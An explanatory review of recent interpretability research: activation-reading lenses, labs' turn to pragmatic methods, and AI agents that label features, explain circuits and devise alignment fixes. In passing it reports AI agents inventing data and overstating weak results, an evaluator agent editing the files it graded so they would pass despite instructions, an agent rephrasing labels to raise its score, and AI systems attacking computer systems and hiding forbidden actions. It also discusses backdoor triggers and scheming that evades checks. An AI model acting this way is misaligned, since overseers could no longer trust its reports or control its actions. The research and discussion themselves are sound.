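The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a much simpler way to read an activation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed table per layer. That table converts an activation into tokens for the concepts the activation represents. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a successful reading at a middle layer might include "Texas".

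Unreliable measurements can distort the average. Suppose a small change in an activation affects the score for "Texas" by a factor of 2 at one position, 4 at another and 30 at a third where the measurement is unreliable. The average is 12, but the two reliable values average 3. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

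The lens needs no feature labels because it uses the model's own vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word pieces. This limits it to concepts that a single token can express. With an NLA, researchers could read that a model suspects its user is a Russian speaker, whereas a lens could show them only fragments such as "Russian".

### Whether researchers still need a list

Tools like these make the choice between compact findings and feature catalogues less important when the question is what one activation contains. A person can read the answer directly, and the verbaliser's weights hold the equivalent of the dictionary, which nobody has to read. But each description applies to only one token in one text. To get a compact finding, a researcher still has to find a pattern, state it as a rule and test it, as with the Russian answers.

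An NLA also cannot replace a complete catalogue, because it has no list of features that researchers could check for dangerous ones. It may be unable to describe some of the information in an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model might not be able to describe even though other methods could detect it.

An NLA also doesn't explain how a model computes anything. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, argues that researchers can't trace a description to any part of the activation and that the verbaliser may invent the reasoning they want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a similar tool to describe what happens between two layers, but this work is at an early stage. For now, dictionaries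 and attribution graphs remain useful for checking an NLA's descriptions.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda and colleagues say they changed direction because they were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own, and because most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over many steps. They also point out that newer models show behaviours worth studying directly, such as deception and evaluation awareness.

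Their experience with sparse autoencoders was an important reason. They spent much of 2024 on designs that reconstructed activations more accurately for a given number of active features, but they didn't know how much accuracy would be enough or how much an improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tests, such as their comparison with linear probes, and came to value dictionaries mainly for discovery.

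The team now starts from a problem with a measurable result and tries simple methods first, including prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers can still explore without a specific problem, but they aim to spend only about two weeks exploring before they look for a task that would test their ideas. This approach will tend to produce compact findings, since researchers turn to a catalogue only when simpler methods have failed or nobody has a hypothesis.

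Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team had mainly aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with failures of the old approach. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less in future. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to this. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict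 how training will affect a model's alignment.

Both companies may still consider dictionaries useful despite the change of priorities, and Anthropic was still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June 2026. But an investigator who has to explain an incident to the public needs a result that people can follow, and a list of millions of features won't provide that by itself.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

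Defenders of the older goal argue that only a full understanding could justify strong claims about a model. The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of being sure that an AI system reports its beliefs honestly. It asks whether the pragmatic approach can do more than make existing safety strategies somewhat more effective. The challenge is fair, because the Sonnet 4.5 experiment could not have ruled out other reasons for the model's good behaviour.

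A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that scientists can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be used. The commenter's examples are Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have explained in advance what their theories would be good for, and might never have developed them if they had considered only work likely to prove useful within ten years. Sparse autoencoders give this argument some support. Researchers developed them for language models in the hope of breaking networks into their basic parts, and OpenAI then used one to investigate a practical safety problem.

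Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that ambitious work could succeed, but they want to judge it by its results on practical tasks, like any other method. This standard disadvantages research whose main benefit would come only at the end. Half of a complete feature list might do no better than a simple probe on any available task, yet still be a necessary step towards a guarantee. But without such tests, researchers could spend years improving a measure that has little to do with understanding. The DeepMind team believes this happened to its own work in 2024.

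The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely a complete account is. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The evidence so far favours that view for anything as large as a commercial model, since millions of connections remained even in Turner and colleagues' one-layer transformer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It agrees that research should stay close to models' actual behaviour, but argues that the pragmatic approach also misses something and proposes training AI systems to produce the explanations.

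## Experiments with AI agents that do interpretability research

An interpretability agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing another model's activations. It decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Researchers tested several of these agents in 2026 and found that they were good at suggesting what a feature or component does but less reliable at checking whether their suggestions were right.

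### How an agent tests an idea

One-shot labelling ends with the model's first answer, but an agent works in a loop:

1. It observes how a feature or component behaves on some inputs.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the feature or component does.
3. It intervenes, changing an input or an activation in a way that should have a particular effect if the hypothesis is right.
4. If the effect doesn't appear, it revises the hypothesis and tries again.

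*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small transformer that reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An agent notices that the MLP in the first layer produces different activations for "x" than for other letters, and proposes that this MLP detects "x". To test this, the agent can replace the MLP's output at "a" with its output for "x". If the hypothesis is right, the model's last output should rise from 1/3 to 2/3, as if it had read "c, x, x". If the output stays at 1/3, the agent needs another hypothesis.

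### Explaining the parts of a known circuit

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE that runs this loop on each component of a circuit that researchers have already located. It tries up to three hypotheses per component, then assigns the component to one of five role categories and writes a short note describing its role. Finally, it describes the task the whole circuit performs.

They tested HYVE on 84 small circuits with 163 components in total. Other researchers had made these circuits from short computer programs, so each component's correct role was known in advance and a language model was unlikely to have been trained on descriptions of them. The table shows the results with four language models running the agent.

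| Model running HYVE | Role category correct | Quality of role description (0 to 1) | Task correct | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores overstate the agents' ability. Of the 163 components, 72 belong to one category, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. Qwen put two thirds of the components in the right category but described their roles badly.

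The agents' first hypotheses were usually sensible. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed. Most failures came later, when the agents tested their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis.

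Testing improved the answers less than one might expect. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, the share of tasks identified correctly fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it to follow the loop. It identified as many tasks as HYVE with the same model, but it intervened on only 15 of the circuits. In four cases it never loaded the model and guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

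Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten role descriptions correct and the other two partly correct. Gemini, which had written the best explanations of the small circuits, got only one right, mainly because it treated any component whose activation gave information about the answer as helping to produce that answer. The result comes from a single circuit, but it suggests that success on small artificial models may not carry over to real ones.

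### Memorised answers and doubtful labels

Circuits from published research are more realistic tests, but the published answers may be in the agent's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on six published circuit analyses. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component did, then grouped components with similar roles. Another language model compared the results with the published explanations.

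The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step. The two approaches scored about the same, and neither consistently matched the human explanations. The agent designed sensible follow-up experiments, such as checking whether an attention head behaved the same way with companies as with people, but the scores depended only on its final answers.

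One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed individual heads and their published roles. This knowledge would have been easy to miss during the experiments, because Claude never said it recognised the task, rarely used the original paper's terms, and made mistakes in its answers. For some other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

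To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If Claude were only reciting the published answer, the noise should make little difference to its accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed while the noise level α was 0.7 or less but fell substantially above that, so Claude was using the experimental results at least in part. Its accuracy may have held steady at lower noise levels because it remembered the answer or because it recovered the real pattern from the noisy data.

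The human explanations were also not reliable enough to use for grading. One published analysis describes an attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent could therefore lose marks for describing this head accurately.

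Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. A good grouping puts interchangeable heads together, and the researchers score how well it does so from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published ones between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The published groupings generally scored higher than the agent's, but for one circuit the scores were almost equal, at 0.02 and 0.01. The test also doesn't measure whether the description of each group is right.

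### Finding one feature among 131,072

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, gave agents a concept and asked them to find the best feature for it in a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 entries. The benchmark, from September 2026, has 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats, tax filing and clinical symptoms. The agents write their own test passages and see which features respond, then submit a single feature number. Tan and colleagues score it in three ways:

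- **Rank** compares how prominent the feature is with a reference feature for the same concept. Both are ranked by activation among all the dictionary's features on passages about the concept, and the score is 200 × reference rank ÷ (submitted rank + reference rank). If the reference ranks 5th on average and the submitted feature ranks 15th, the score is 50.
- **Selectivity** is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), with the AUROC calculated for telling passages about the concept from other passages.
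- **Steering** measures how much more the model's answers express the concept when the feature is strengthened. A judge rates this from 0 to 4, and the researchers convert the increase to a score out of 100.

The overall score is the average of the three. The table shows results for the best agent in each category and for the agent with the lowest overall score.

| Source of the feature | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
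|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best agents nearly matched the reference features on selectivity. Kimi K3's score corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965, compared with 0.995 for the references. But the best steering score among the agents was only slightly more than half the references' score.

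The steering gap probably exaggerates the agents' weakness. Their search tool measured activations but didn't let them steer the model, so they couldn't test a feature's steering effect, the property on which they later did worst, before submitting it. Anthropic's experiment with "green" features showed that features that respond to the same text can have very different effects on the output. Tan and colleagues also took some of the expert references from features that Neuronpedia already offered for steering and selected others by comparing candidates on sample texts, so the agents weren't compared with people who attempted the same task under the same conditions.

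The overall score also rewards resemblance to the reference. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.75, better than the reference's 85. But the feature responded weakly, so on average it ranked about 49 times as far down as the reference. It received a rank score of 3.97 and an overall score of 64.2, compared with 95 overall for the reference, even though someone who wanted the model to write in Portuguese would have had no reason to prefer the reference.

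Other low scores reflect real mistakes. In two examples, the agent designed a good experiment but misread the result. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a "Portuguese" feature that had responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 found that its candidate feature for clinical symptoms responded strongly to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but dismissed the response as negligible and submitted the feature.

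Agents could also use such experiments well. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded to sentences about cats but also to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat", rejected it and then found the reference feature.

Testing more features didn't reliably produce better results. Kimi K3 tested an average of 32 features per concept and Claude Opus 5 tested 80, yet their overall scores were almost equal. Scores tended to rise with a model's general ability (the benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.80 with a broad index of model performance), so newer models will probably do better at this task.

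### Whether experiments produce better labels

Agents can also improve the label of a feature that someone has already chosen. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a system with two parts. One searches for features that respond differently to different groups of prompts, such as French texts and texts in other languages. The other starts with a one-shot label, writes some passages that should activate the feature and some that shouldn't, and uses the results to revise the label up to four times.

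For one feature, the one-shot label referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels added that the text was in informal French. The system can also report that a feature has several unrelated meanings instead of forcing them into one label.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The one-shot label was ranked against up to four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and the GPT-4o mini result is well below it. The French example shows that revision can help, but these percentages don't show that it usually does.

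*Multi-shot AutoInterp* provides better evidence on features that are hard to explain. Its agents also test and revise their labels, and on difficult features these labels predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than labels from existing methods. The agents explained some features that had seemed meaningless to the researchers, including one that responds to tokens expressing parallels between concepts. Some features may therefore seem impossible to interpret only because nobody has run the right experiment on them.

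Parkhamchuk and Payne found no average improvement in a similar comparison. They first examined 50 one-shot labels and judged 19 inadequate, usually because the label was too broad, was too narrow, or missed the feature's effect on the output. They then built an agent with tools to address these problems and compared its labels with one-shot labels on 27 features. Human interpretability researchers labelled the same features, with tools for testing prompts and steering the model. Every label received three scores. For the first two, a language model used the label to predict which passages and which tokens would activate the feature. The third score measured how close the label's meaning was to that of the passages.

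| Source of the labels | Predicting passages | Predicting tokens | Similarity of meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot labelling | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The human experts scored worst, probably more because of the scoring method than because of their understanding. For one feature, the one-shot label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% at predicting passages, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. For another feature, a human's explanation that it anticipates a next token related to applications scored 55%, while a one-shot label that described only the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the language model doing the scoring had trouble applying labels with qualifications, even when those labels were more accurate.

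The agent also adapted to the scoring. Steering didn't improve its scores, and it rarely used the steering tool. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times without running another experiment, gaining two percentage points. As Parkhamchuk and Payne improved the agent's instructions, its labels became more like the one-shot labels.

They see the results as weak evidence that the features limit how well any short label can score. Their explanation is plausible, since many features respond to a mixture of things when weakly active. But the low human scores can't show that this limit exists if the test penalises accurate labels. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have used the tools better.

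Labelling a feature with an agent that runs experiments cost between $0.39 and $1.70, compared with about one cent for the one-shot labels priced earlier. Labelling the 12 million working entries in the largest Sonnet dictionary this way would cost roughly $5 million to $20 million. It would make more sense to use agents on the few features that matter for a particular question.

### Checking what agents report

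An agent that writes up a whole study can introduce errors that no label score would reveal. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research. An agent produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten investigating open questions such as which components handle sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers.

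Some of the agent's conclusions contradicted its own results. In one replication, the circuit it had identified retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means the circuit slightly favored the wrong one. The agent still wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. In another study, removing the supposedly important circuit had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In a third, the agent measured performance on the first 20 examples without saying so.

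Bai and colleagues built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to find such problems. It reads the report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they hold in new settings. Human experts used the same checklist and found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts had missed. It took less than half an hour on most of the agent-produced studies, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per study across all 30. When the evaluator only read the reports and ran no code, it agreed with the experts about 45% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the full version.

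The 51 extra problems overstate the agent's advantage somewhat. The agent ran three times on each study, and a problem counted if any run found it, whereas one expert reviewed each study once. Some differences depended on interpretation, such as whether repeated code is a fault. But some of the extra problems were clearly real. For example, the experts found nothing wrong with the study that had measured performance on only its first 20 examples.

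More than 90% of the 30 studies had at least one reproducibility problem. The human repositories had such problems too, and one lacked the code for two of its reported experiments. Humans therefore also produce unreliable research, although agents can produce it much faster.

The evaluator also needs checking, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was assessing so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, one of its researchers argues that the main difficulty is now reviewing and trusting the agents' work, rather than getting them to run experiments (Tan, 2025). Tan also says that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate the evaluator.

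Researchers who use agents every day describe similar problems. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) reports that the company's agents tend to be too optimistic. When they couldn't obtain data for an experiment, they sometimes invented it. They also presented weak results as meaningful and accepted suspiciously perfect results that were due to bugs. Goodfire has other AI models criticise the agents' work, sometimes while the experiment is still running, but says that human checking is increasingly the bottleneck.

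Goodfire also sees advantages in using agents for research. Several agents can try different approaches to the same question at once, and only one has to find something useful. An unchecked experiment does less harm than unchecked software, because researchers can ignore it and continue their own work. This applies to exploratory experiments, but less so once other results depend on them. Agreement between agents may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because copies of one model can make the same mistake.

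Barez and colleagues recommend that people set the aims and standards, let automated systems do most of the analysis, and then review a random sample of the results, perhaps 5%. They would treat any result as a hypothesis until a person or a causal test has checked it. In a study with 20 conclusions, a 5% sample is a single conclusion, so it would be better to check them all. A 5% sample of a catalogue with 12 million entries is 600,000 labels, which would take one person about ten months to read at ten seconds each, without running any experiments.

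### Looking for a new general principle

In nearly all of these studies, the agent's task is to produce an entry in a list or identify the role of a component in a particular circuit. The answer in Tan, He and colleagues' benchmark is one feature number. HYVE and the agent in Haklay and colleagues' study explain circuits that people had already located, and the labelling systems describe individual features. Even the open questions in Bai and colleagues' study mostly concern the circuit for one behaviour. These results can be short, but few are compact findings that a researcher could apply to another model.

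A benchmark for more general findings would be harder to build. It is easy to specify which component of an artificial circuit detects a particular letter, but nobody can write down an undiscovered principle in advance. Bai and colleagues tested whether findings carried over to new models, but there was disagreement about what counted as success. In some cases their evaluator checked only whether early layers had a similar role in another model, which the human experts considered too superficial.

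Goodfire's agents came closer to general findings in open-ended work. One searched a dictionary of features from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and identified a feature for a type of RNA, a catalogue entry that human researchers had already found. Another found a direction in an image model's weights that researchers could remove to reduce unwanted memorisation. This result is short and useful, but Goodfire describes it for only one model.

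No agent seems to have discovered a new general principle about how language models work in research published in 2026, although a case could have gone unnoticed. The nearest example is a better method for building feature dictionaries. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Claude to improve sparse autoencoders on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations whose true features are known. The benchmark's F1 score, which is 1 at best, combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real occurrences detected. Claude raised the score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day with occasional help from the researcher.

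Part of the improvement came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. Claude found the paper, adapted the algorithm for a sparse autoencoder and combined it with Matryoshka training. Bussmann, who had given the same task to a group of Claude agents two weeks earlier, reported a different solution that scored 0.989. That solution checks whether removing each active entry would make the reconstruction worse.

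These methods are short enough for a person to learn and reuse, so agents can evidently produce more than lists. But they improve a tool for making catalogues and don't explain anything about a language model. Their gains may also depend on the benchmark. A commenter on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* suspects that many of the high scores came from over-optimising for one artificial model, and proposes testing the method on a range of artificial models before real ones.

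## Which form automated research is likely to produce

AI agents have so far produced mostly feature labels, descriptions of circuits and better tools, but later agents may produce something else. There are four plausible forecasts:

- Agents will mostly produce catalogues, because labels are cheap, a computer can score them, and more computing power buys more of them.
- They will mostly produce compact findings, because a capable system can shorten its results on request and people prefer clear ones.
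- They will mostly produce fixes, meaning changes to training that make a model behave better without anyone knowing why.
- The form will depend on what developers reward and on who has to read the result.

### Labels cost less to write than to read

A one-shot label costs about one cent to write. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and at that rate ten seconds of reading costs 42 cents. A laboratory could buy about 100 million labels for $1 million, but it would need about $42 million more to have someone read each one for ten seconds.

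If we count entries, the catalogue forecast will almost certainly come true, because labelling one large dictionary produces more statements about a model than researchers could ever make by hand. But if agents write millions of labels, people may read few of them, since other agents will probably search the labels and pass on only the answer to a particular question. OpenAI's researchers already worked this way when they narrowed 2.1 million features to one that controls a toxic persona.

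### Asking a model to be brief

An agent can always shorten a report, but the summary may not be a finding. Suppose an agent has labelled 5,000 features that are active when a model refuses a request. If asked to be brief, it could write "Many of these features relate to harm", which is true but predicts very little. It could also write "Removing this direction stops the model from refusing", which is about as short and could be shown false by an experiment.

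To write the more useful sentence, the agent has to recognise which of its results matters. The best evidence about this skill comes from outside interpretability, so it applies only by analogy. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI graded six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in an agent choosing between explanations. Models are improving quickly, so these weaknesses may not last.

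Readers' preference for clarity can also do harm. A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* defines "slop" as work whose faults are so subtle that it is hard to tell from good work. Agents trained to please readers could write a lot of it, particularly when the behaviour they are studying has no short explanation.

### Fixes without explanations

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for the forecast that agents will mostly produce fixes. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could also see what the other agents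 had tried.

The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the method covers:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 0.5 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.08 on another, the ordinary average is 0.29 but the geometric mean is 0.2.

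The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so some of their lead is luck. Anthropic also reports that agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

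Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the fixes also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general ability, which could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### What people can learn from a fix

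The agents wrote a "mini-paper" about each method before testing it, describing its motivation, training data and objective. A monitoring model rejected methods whose code didn't match the description. This is a useful safeguard, but the agents produced 1,601 methods, and a person would need 267 hours to read all the mini-papers at ten minutes each. A mini-paper also gives only the agent's reason for expecting the method to work. A good score is much better evidence for the method than for that reason, because a method can succeed for reasons the agent never considered.

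Most of the ideas were not new. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that human researchers had already published. Some methods also relied on interpretability. Anthropic says that agents working on sycophancy used steering to produce cleaner training examples, and Chen and colleagues report that methods for resisting jailbreaks included editing the refusal direction, a compact finding by human researchers. Agents that produced only fixes wouldn't add new findings of this kind for later fixes to use.

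The study did lead to two short conclusions. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data, they found that the objective mattered more. They also found that improvements from optimising for a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues learned both by comparing runs, whereas the agents' task was only to raise the score.

Knowing why a fix works would help developers predict where it will fail. The study followed Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the agents beat human researchers but that their gains vanished in production.

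The later study had more success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent had been optimising for that audit, so the result doesn't show how well the fix would work elsewhere.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have recently turned towards practical results, which also favours fixes. However, Lindsey's list of the Anthropic team's tasks includes "legible public communication" about the causes of misbehaviour, and a new training method can't provide that by itself.

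### Results that nobody can check

Benchmarks make fixes relatively safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, consider work without such a test. They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. Its final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

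Some errors would occur in individual studies. Agents can make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, such as revealing a test's purpose to the model by naming the file "scheming_test.py", and reviewers may not think to look for them. More advanced agents may also use concepts that people don't have, or rules of thumb learned from more data than anyone could read. People couldn't evaluate arguments built on these, however much time they had.

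Other errors would come from combining studies that are individually sound. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a model is scheming and receive ten papers, each reporting evidence that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on one doubtful assumption and so count as one piece of evidence, it falls only to about 33%. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select a few key papers to avoid this problem, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

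In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but developers might discover a mistake in a safety assessment only after deploying a dangerous model. Human research has this problem too, and Bowkis and colleagues argue only that automation is likely to make it worse.

Carlsmith is more optimistic because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. In "number-go-up" work, researchers only have to check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes correct new predictions. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle the question, so researchers have to rely on thinking and argument, which have a much worse record.

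Agents already produce so many labels and fixes partly because both can be scored numerically. Testing a compact finding is normal science, but deciding which findings matter, and whether together they make a model safe to release, is closer to conceptual research. Carlsmith hopes that agents can do much of the work that people can test, and that this will help people evaluate the rest.

People can also judge the process that produced a result. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is reliable can read it, or find out who wrote and reviewed it. Similarly, developers could study how an agent behaves on tasks they can check to predict how it behaves on tasks they can't. If that worked, results wouldn't have to be short for people to trust them. But a scheming agent could behave well on the tasks people check, so Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect and prevent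 scheming.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* proposes rewarding agents for responding well to evidence, using questions on which the human graders have no strong opinions. Developers could then withhold recent research from an agent's training data and see whether it makes the same discoveries. In interpretability, for example, they could test whether an agent that has never read about the refusal direction can find it. This would partly solve the problem of building a benchmark for general findings, but there are few well-established findings to use, and a model trained only on older text might be a weaker researcher.

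### Changing what agents are rewarded for

The forecast that everything depends on rewards is hard to refute because it fits any outcome. Researchers could test it by giving the same agents different rewards and comparing what they produce. Chen and colleagues did something close to this in two extra runs, where they accepted a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently new. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41.

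The new methods scored at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the behavioural audit, the new method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, while the new method for sycophancy did worse. Two runs are not many, but they suggest that agents rely on published techniques partly because of what researchers ask for. Researchers could run the same experiment with a judge that rewards simple methods or testable explanations.

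Bowkis and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for compressing research. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new outputs that keep as much of the information as possible. A separate agent would read only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original studies. If it predicted 55% correctly without the outputs and 85% with them, the score would be the improvement of 30 percentage points. Developers could train agents to increase this score, and reviewers would have much less to read.

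This is the most direct proposal for getting short results from automated research, but it has two weaknesses. First, a short version that predicts the original conclusions perfectly will also reproduce the errors they share. To catch those errors, researchers would have to check whether it also predicts the results of new experiments. Second, the agent that reads the short version may understand text too dense for any person to follow. Testing some of the results on human readers would help, but it would be slower and more expensive.

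### Simpler proofs after the first one

Mathematics offers an encouraging analogy. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labelled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". A computer had checked the proof, so mathematicians knew it was correct before they fully understood it.

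Simpler versions followed. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted new proofs within days. Both aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Mazor and Pass came up with the main ideas themselves but used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches.

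The first version an AI system produces is therefore not always the simplest. But people had good reasons to simplify this proof because the problem was famous and they knew the result was true. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow discusses complaints about the writing in 712 mathematics papers that OpenAI released at once. He hopes to see simpler versions of some of the important ones, and adds that Claude writes up proofs better than the OpenAI model that found them. Proof checkers accept clumsy proofs as readily as elegant ones, so requiring only correctness does not encourage clear writing.

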